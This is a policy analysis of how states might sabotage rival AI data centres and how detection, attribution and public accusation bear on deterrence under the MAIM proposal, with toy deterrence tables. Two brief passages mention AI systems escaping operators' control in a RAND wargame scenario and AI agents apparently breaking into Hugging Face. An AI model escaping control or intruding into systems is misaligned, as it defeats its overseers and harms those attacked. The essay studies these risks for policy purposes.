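The UN experts' 2015 report also included a norm against deliberately damaging critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and the 2021 group added guidance on it. Each government decides which of its sectors are critical, so a government could designate AI data centres as critical. Doing so before an attack would make a later complaint more convincing, although the norm is voluntary.

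### Reasons to accuse

A government can announce what it knows, complain privately to the attacker's government, or share its findings only with officials and trusted partners. Egloff and Smeets (2021) argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that it should first decide what it wants an accusation to achieve.

One purpose of a public accusation is to establish which behaviour is unacceptable. Accusing a state of destroying hardware serves this purpose better than accusing it of spying, because nearly all states spy. But an accusation carries less weight if the accuser does the same, and the US and Israel are widely believed to have created Stuxnet. Any government that wants to keep the option of sabotaging a rival's AI project also has a reason not to condemn such attacks too broadly.

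An accusation can also make the attacker's work harder. Egloff and Smeets describe how Switzerland published technical details of an operation by Turla, the Russian group that took over Iranian hackers' tools. This may have forced Turla to rebuild some of its own tools. They also cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosures often made the groups pause but didn't deter them from similar attacks. An attacker that used only common tools, as in the 2023 attack on American routers, would lose little if those tools were exposed.

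Publishing technical details can also help other possible victims. An official at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, told CBS News in 2020 that network owners fix a weakness faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it. After an attack on GPUs, other operators could search their own servers for the same firmware. The government could give them the details they need without naming a state, so helping them is a good reason to publish the technical findings but a weaker reason to accuse anyone.

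Naming a state is more useful when the government wants other countries to act. Allies find it easier to join sanctions against a named state, and a formal complaint at the UN has to identify the state it is against. Egloff and Smeets also mention a less admirable motive, that a successful case can help an intelligence agency defend its budget.

### Reasons to stay silent

The strongest evidence often comes from sources that a government needs to protect. If A has recorded officials in B discussing the attack and publishes the recording, B would know where to look for the leak. A might then miss the preparations for another attack. Egloff and Smeets add that an adversary's reaction to being exposed sometimes reveals new information, but a government would have to plan carefully to benefit from that.

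An announcement could also help the attacker measure its success. A state that has sabotaged a data centre from a distance may not know how many GPUs it destroyed. If the victim announces that it has lost 10,000, the attacker learns that the method works, and other rivals learn that the site is vulnerable. The victim could accuse the attacker without giving numbers, but journalists and investors would try to uncover them.

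Both governments may want to avoid escalation. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes keep each other's covert operations secret to stop a limited conflict from growing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. The US knew this but did not publicise it, because public anger could have made it harder to avoid a wider war with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also showed restraint by hiding its pilots' role and limiting where they flew.

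A similar arrangement is conceivable after an attack on GPUs. The victim state could complain privately to the attacker, strengthen its defences and let the attacker stop without public humiliation. If the victim made a public accusation, its voters might demand retaliation that its leaders wanted to avoid.

But the secret would be harder to keep than in Korea, because the operator's staff, the manufacturer, insurers and outside investigators might all know about the damage. Egloff and Smeets also warn that security companies or the media may publish before a government is ready. If A stayed silent, B might think that A had not noticed the attack or considered such attacks acceptable. A private complaint would reduce this risk but would not show other states that A objected.

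The company that owns the GPUs has its own reasons not to disclose the sabotage. Doing so could lower its share price, worry its customers and encourage lawsuits, although reporting rules may force it to reveal some of the facts.

Blaming a state can also be expensive for the victim, because many insurance policies exclude acts of war. After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck's claim of about $1.4 billion, partly on the grounds that Russia was responsible. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude certain damaging attacks by states. An operator with such a policy might lose its payout if its government publicly blamed a state for the attack.

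### How the US and its allies accuse

The US often makes its accusations through criminal charges. The 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers came out while the US and China were preparing for a presidential summit, and Egloff and Smeets think the timing gave the US leverage and brought hacking to the presidents' attention. An indictment can contain a lot of detail, but it needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Officers who stay in their own country are unlikely to face trial, so a court may never test the evidence.

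Allies also make joint statements, as they did after NotPetya. An accusation from several governments is harder to dismiss than an accusation from one, but agreeing on the wording takes time. The US and its four closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have become faster at this with practice. If they all rely on the same intelligence, their conclusions are less independent than they look.

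The Dutch government published unusually good evidence against Russia in October 2018. Four Russian military intelligence officers had flown to Amsterdam that April on diplomatic passports. Three days later, Dutch officers caught them in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch released photographs of the equipment, copies of the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to a Moscow airport. Russia denied the charge.

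Egloff and Smeets note that the disclosure did little or no harm to the Dutch and British intelligence services, because the evidence came from the arrest. If the Dutch had learned the same facts by hacking Russian military intelligence, they could hardly have presented them at a press conference. The Dutch also kept the case secret for almost six months, which gave them time to coordinate with Britain. If GPUs were attacked from another continent, there would probably be no evidence as easy to show publicly.

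### China's accusation against the NSA

China also accuses other states. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, a step similar to a US indictment.

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates the country's standard time. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that the NSA had exploited weaknesses in an unnamed foreign phone brand's messaging service in 2022 to steal information from staff devices. It also alleged that the agency had used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's internal networks.

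The ministry emphasised what could have happened. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) lists possible failures of communications, finance, electricity, transport and even space launches. If the NSA stole information and broke into a network, as the ministry alleges, but damaged nothing, the operation would not be a use of force by the Tallinn experts' standard. It could still have been preparation for sabotage, since an intruder needs access to a system before disrupting it.

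*China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), from the Chinese state television network CGTN, describes the evidence as conclusive. The security company Rescana (2025) summarised the first press reports, found no technical evidence in them, and noted that the US Embassy had not directly addressed the allegations.

However, China's national incident response team, CNCERT, did publish technical findings. *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*, by Efficient Ops, reports that these findings included the names of several malicious programs, internet addresses the attackers had used, and dates. The attackers installed an early version of one program, Back_eleven, between August 2023 and March 2024.

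Other investigators can search their own records for these addresses and programs, but the details do not prove that the NSA was responsible. Internet addresses alone rarely identify an attacker, and several NSA hacking tools leaked online in 2016 and 2017, so a resemblance to those tools would be weak evidence. China may be keeping better evidence secret, as Western governments often say they do.

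Rupp (2024) argues in *Striking the Right Balance* that states should explain and justify their accusations, because the states they accuse are usually their adversaries. By that standard, CNCERT's list is more than Britain and the US offered when they first blamed Russia for NotPetya. But private companies had already linked NotPetya to a known group of hackers, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on officials' word.

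## What detection and attribution mean for deterrence

A government that knows who destroyed its GPUs can retaliate, and a rival that expects this may decide not to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on a threat from the rival instead. The rival fears the superintelligence that the government is building, and threatens to sabotage the project to make the government slow down.

A cannot carry out its threat without deciding that B was responsible. Researchers disagree about whether B's threat also depends on attribution.

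### Whether MAIM needs attribution

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence work. A state can see a nuclear attack coming, recognise it as an attack and tell who launched it. Its own weapons would survive and very probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that four of these seven conditions, including clear attribution, are missing for AI and that the other three are uncertain. They worry that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, or that a swarm of AI systems could attack with no identifiable operator.

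Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and his colleague Adam Khoja think this is the wrong standard. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they argue that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM acts before its rival's project is finished. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, MAIM "doesn’t depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who would be behind it.

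If a state expects to lose its GPUs before it can finish a project, it has less reason to buy them, whoever destroys them. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave a state worse off even if its project succeeds.

But denial requires sabotage that works. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Operators could switch off their machines before an attack reached them all, and Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Estimates of how quickly a country could replace destroyed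 computing power also suggest that sabotage would only cause a delay.

If A expects sabotage to cause only a delay, it may carry on. B would then need to threaten something worse or offer a bargain, and in either case A would have to know who was making the demand. So MAIM can work without attribution only to the extent that sabotage is effective by itself.

Poor attribution would also help MAIM by making it harder for A to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that A could deter sabotage by threatening retaliation, and point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But B would have less to fear from such a threat if A could not tell who had attacked it. Their objections about attribution and retaliation therefore partly cancel out.

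### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival states to discuss in advance which AI projects they would not tolerate. If communication fails, they argue, early escalations would "act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reports a similar argument that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. He places unattributed sabotage near the bottom of his own escalation ladder.

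For sabotage to work as a message, A has to realise that its losses were deliberate, know which state caused them, and understand what it did to provoke them. This is in tension with the claim that attribution doesn't matter. If A blames a bad batch of GPUs, it will replace them without changing its behaviour. If it finds sabotage but suspects both China and Russia, it may not know which state's red line it crossed, and the two might well have different ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

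A also needs to believe that the attacks would stop if it complied. GPUs fail every day for ordinary reasons, so A might not notice that B had ended a quiet campaign. Unless B told A that it had stopped, A could conclude that slowing down had achieved nothing.

None of this requires public proof. B could warn A privately that it would act if A began fully automated AI research, then attack soon after A did. It could also admit the attack afterwards and include details only the attacker would know, so that A could rule out an impostor. A diplomatic channel would help. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set one up.

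I think this means most of Hendrycks and Khoja's position still holds. The saboteur can identify itself to the victim, so MAIM does not need investigators who can prove to the world who was responsible.

If B warns A to stop, it loses the protection of anonymity. The warning is close to a confession, so A can retaliate even if it had no hope of tracing the attack. B therefore has to choose, for each attack, between hiding and sending a message. A slow attack that passes for ordinary failures might gain B a few days, but A would not recognise it as a warning.

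### How retaliation could deter a saboteur

A simple model shows how much detection and attribution contribute to A's threat. Retaliation should deter B if:

p(detection) × p(attribution given detection) × cost of retaliation > benefit of sabotage

Suppose A has a 95% chance of detecting an attack by B, and a 60% chance of correctly blaming B if it does. If A retaliates whenever it correctly blames B, B faces a 57% chance of retaliation. To deter B, its loss from retaliation would then have to be more than 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75, times its gain from the sabotage.

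| Situation | Detection | Attribution | Cost needed, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large attack | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.75 |
| Large attack, perfect detection | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Large attack, better attribution | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| Slow attack | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Slow attack, better attribution | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Slow attack, better detection | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

A usually gains more by improving whichever is less likely, detection or attribution. A is already very likely to detect a large, sudden attack, so better attribution makes much more difference there. For a slow attack, better detection matters more, because an operator that doesn't suspect sabotage won't investigate who was responsible.

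Deterrence depends on B's estimate of these probabilities. If A has excellent intelligence sources but keeps them secret, B may attack because it expects not to be caught. A therefore has some reason to reveal how well it can identify attackers, although doing so may put its sources at risk.

The model also assumes that A always retaliates once it has identified the culprit. The previous section gave several reasons why a government might stay silent. If A retaliated only half the time, the cost would have to be about 3.5 times the benefit.

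The threat of very severe retaliation can deter an attack even when the odds of punishment are poor. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a threat can work without specifying exactly which attacks would trigger a response. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. But to retaliate, the US must be able to identify the attacker, at least roughly. Rivals may also have left the grid alone because they had little to gain from attacking it outside a war.

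The attacker's benefit could matter more than either probability. Destroying 1% of a site's GPUs would set the victim back only a few days, so even a modest threat might deter the attack. But MAIM assumes an attacker that fears for its survival, and even perfect attribution would not deter such a state unless A could threaten something comparably bad. Attribution is therefore much better at deterring states that want an advantage than desperate ones.

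### What wrong attribution adds

If A might blame B for an attack that B did not carry out, B gains less by behaving well. Let f be the probability that A would retaliate against B even if B did nothing. Retaliation then deters B only if:

(p(detection) × p(attribution given detection) − f) × cost > benefit

This changes the standard of proof A should want from its investigators. A stricter standard punishes fewer innocent states but lets more guilty ones escape. The figures below are invented, with the probability of detection fixed at 0.95.

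| A's standard of proof | Correct attribution | Retaliation against an innocent B | Cost needed, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.4 |

A government can weaken deterrence by accusing more readily. With these figures, moving from the moderate to the loose standard catches more attacks but deters B less, because B then has a good chance of being punished whether or not it attacks. The table also leaves out the worst result of a mistaken accusation, that A might start a war with an innocent state.

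Wrong attribution can benefit the saboteur. Suppose state C attacks A and thinks that A, if it discovers the attack, has a 20% chance of blaming B. Suppose also that a conflict between A and B would be worth as much to C as the sabotage. With the original probabilities of 0.95 for detection and 0.6 for correct attribution, the penalty needed to deter C rises from 1.75 to about 2.1 times the value of the sabotage.

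### Other conditions for deterrence

MIRI's checklist of seven conditions for deterrence does not include attribution. This makes sense for MAIM's threat, because B is watching a project it already knows is A's. Applying the same list to A's threat of retaliation makes attribution part of seeing whether anyone has crossed the line.

| Condition | B threatens to sabotage A's project | A threatens to retaliate for sabotage |
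|---|---|---|
| The unwanted act always crosses the line | Doubtful, because AI improves gradually | Yes, if the line is the destruction of hardware |
| The threatening state can see the crossing | Difficult from abroad | Often for large losses, less often for small ones or for the culprit |
| The line is clear to both sides | Partly | Fairly easy to state |
| The threat is within the state's power | Delay is likely, complete failure is not | Yes, for a major power |
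| The state would really do it | More believable after small attacks | Depends on how sure it is of the culprit |
| The threat outweighs the gains | Doubtful if the prize is dominance | Doubtful if B fears for its survival |
| The other side responds to costs | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The left-hand column follows MIRI's assessment. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a line, and expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI replies that it might move too fast for a rival to respond, and that even a slower version would leave little room for error. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place, although this would also delay some of AI's benefits.

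In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state counting a rival's chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms, such as the one that let the Chinese company DeepSeek surprise American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it in time, or be spread across many companies and sites. He also warns that spying can itself cause a crisis, because a state watching a rival's project can also steal from it.

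Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state must see what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat, but it needs that threat to get the rival to accept inspections.

Arnold's problems also make sabotage less effective as a warning. If state B mistakes state A's new cloud computing service for a race to superintelligence and sabotages it, A knows that it has crossed no red line. A is therefore more likely to see the attack as aggression than as a warning.

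### How a mistake could escalate

The simplest error is to mistake an accident for an attack. If two rival countries had 40 large sites between them, and each site's alarm went off by chance on one day in 1,000, they would have about 15 false alarms a year. When tensions were low, staff would look for a broken pump or a bad batch of parts.

People judge the same evidence differently in a crisis. In the earlier firmware example, an official who thought tension had made sabotage ten times as common would put its probability at 67% instead of 17%. That adjustment might be reasonable, but it means the governments most likely to suspect sabotage are those already closest to conflict. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, similarly warns that because major powers mistrust each other, AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like intentional escalation.

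Uncertainty about the culprit may not make leaders cautious. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six exercises that the RAND Corporation ran in 2025, in which players acted as the US president's national security advisers. In the scenario, China has a new AI system that fixes weaknesses in its networks, ending long-standing American access to them. Cyberattacks then hit the American economy and Taiwan. The evidence points to China, but the attacker could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

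The players never settled who was responsible, but many still argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining American access before it disappeared. This is limited evidence about what real leaders would do, because the players were role-playing for a few hours and were not risking a war, although some of them had held senior national security posts.

Arnold describes how fear of an attack could produce one. If A thinks B is about to sabotage its project, A may attack first, and B, expecting this, may try to act even sooner. An unexplained loss of GPUs would be especially dangerous at that point, because A could take it for the start of B's campaign.

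Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these risks come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since states would spy on and threaten each other anyway. However, using early sabotage to send messages would create more incidents that governments could misinterpret.

Public talk about sabotage also makes it easier to frame someone for it. CNAS recommends that the US hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. CNAS writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and says they should be considered last. He also wants Washington to work out what intelligence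 it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a Global Times editorial from Chinese state media, stresses CNAS's links to official Washington and calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". CNAS does not speak for the US government, and an exercise is not a decision to attack. If thousands of GPUs failed at a Chinese site, though, investigators might see an American report on sabotage as a reason to suspect the US. The same report would be available to them if a third state had destroyed the GPUs in the hope that China would blame the US.

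### Whether better defences lead to missiles

Delaney suggests that if one state made its data centres impossible to hack, a frightened rival might bomb them instead. One policy he lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American race is for the US not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of its projects and sabotage them more easily, so they would have less reason to escalate to physical strikes.

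Hardening a site against intruders and monitoring its hardware could have opposite effects. Suppose that B would lose 1.5 units if A retaliated for a cyberattack and 5 if A retaliated for a missile strike, and that A would always know who had fired the missile. B gains 1 unit from stopping A's project if it only wants an advantage, and 10 if it fears for its survival. The table shows B's expected net gain or loss from each kind of attack.

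| A's defences | Cyberattack, benefit 1 | Missile, benefit 1 | Cyberattack, benefit 10 | Missile, benefit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.95, attribution 0.6 | +0.1 | −4 | +9.1 | +5 |
| Attribution improved to 0.9 | −0.3 | −4 | +8.7 | +5 |
| Also hardened, so only 30% of cyberattacks succeed | −1.0 | −4 | +1.7 | +5 |

Better attribution deters B if B only wants an advantage. If B fears for its survival, hardening pushes it towards missiles by making a cyberattack likely to fail, but better attribution does not. Delaney's concern is therefore reasonable for a state in that position, but it applies to hardening and is not a reason for A to monitor its GPUs less carefully.

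The result depends on A responding less harshly to cyberattacks than to missiles. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the US hardens its projects, keeps rivals guessing about them, and commits itself to massive retaliation for any sabotage. If A's response to a cyberattack also cost B 5 units, the desperate B in the middle row would expect to gain 5.7 from a cyberattack and 5 from a missile, so it would have little reason left to prefer the cyberattack.

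Missiles would probably be even less attractive than the table implies. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the US would know was non-nuclear, so an attack on a data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war. But he is not confident that either side would hold back. He estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM's dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying a 70% chance that China comes to fear disempowerment, a 60% chance that it then attacks, and a 60% chance that the US then backs down.

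There are also strong reasons not to leave a site vulnerable on purpose. Barnett and Scher explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a regime of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to get in. Meeting both conditions may be impossible now that AI agents can break into a company with no government behind them, as they probably did at Hugging Face.

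A weakness that allows sabotage may also allow theft, so B could use it to speed up its own project. The weakness would also let in more potential attackers, which would lengthen the list of suspects and make a false flag easier.

It also would not guarantee that a conflict stayed in computer networks, since MAIM's escalation ladder extends to physical strikes. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Those strikes were retaliation for a war, so the quality of cybersecurity at the sites would hardly have mattered.

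Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does it anyway and refuses transparency, they would treat this as confirmation of belligerent intentions. The refusal seems much better evidence than the hardening, because companies also need good security to keep out criminals.

A could instead prepare to recover faster from attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, as part of a strategy for avoiding disaster rather than winning the race. For a data centre operator, this could mean keeping spare GPUs and transformers and spreading work across several sites. If quick recovery cut the desperate B's benefit from 10 units to 4, a missile strike would leave B 1 unit worse off, and a cyberattack on a hardened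 site would also leave it slightly worse off. A would also have more time to investigate before deciding whether to retaliate. But if A used its resilience to keep racing, B might conclude that it could no longer stop the project by attacking data centres, and consider a wider war.
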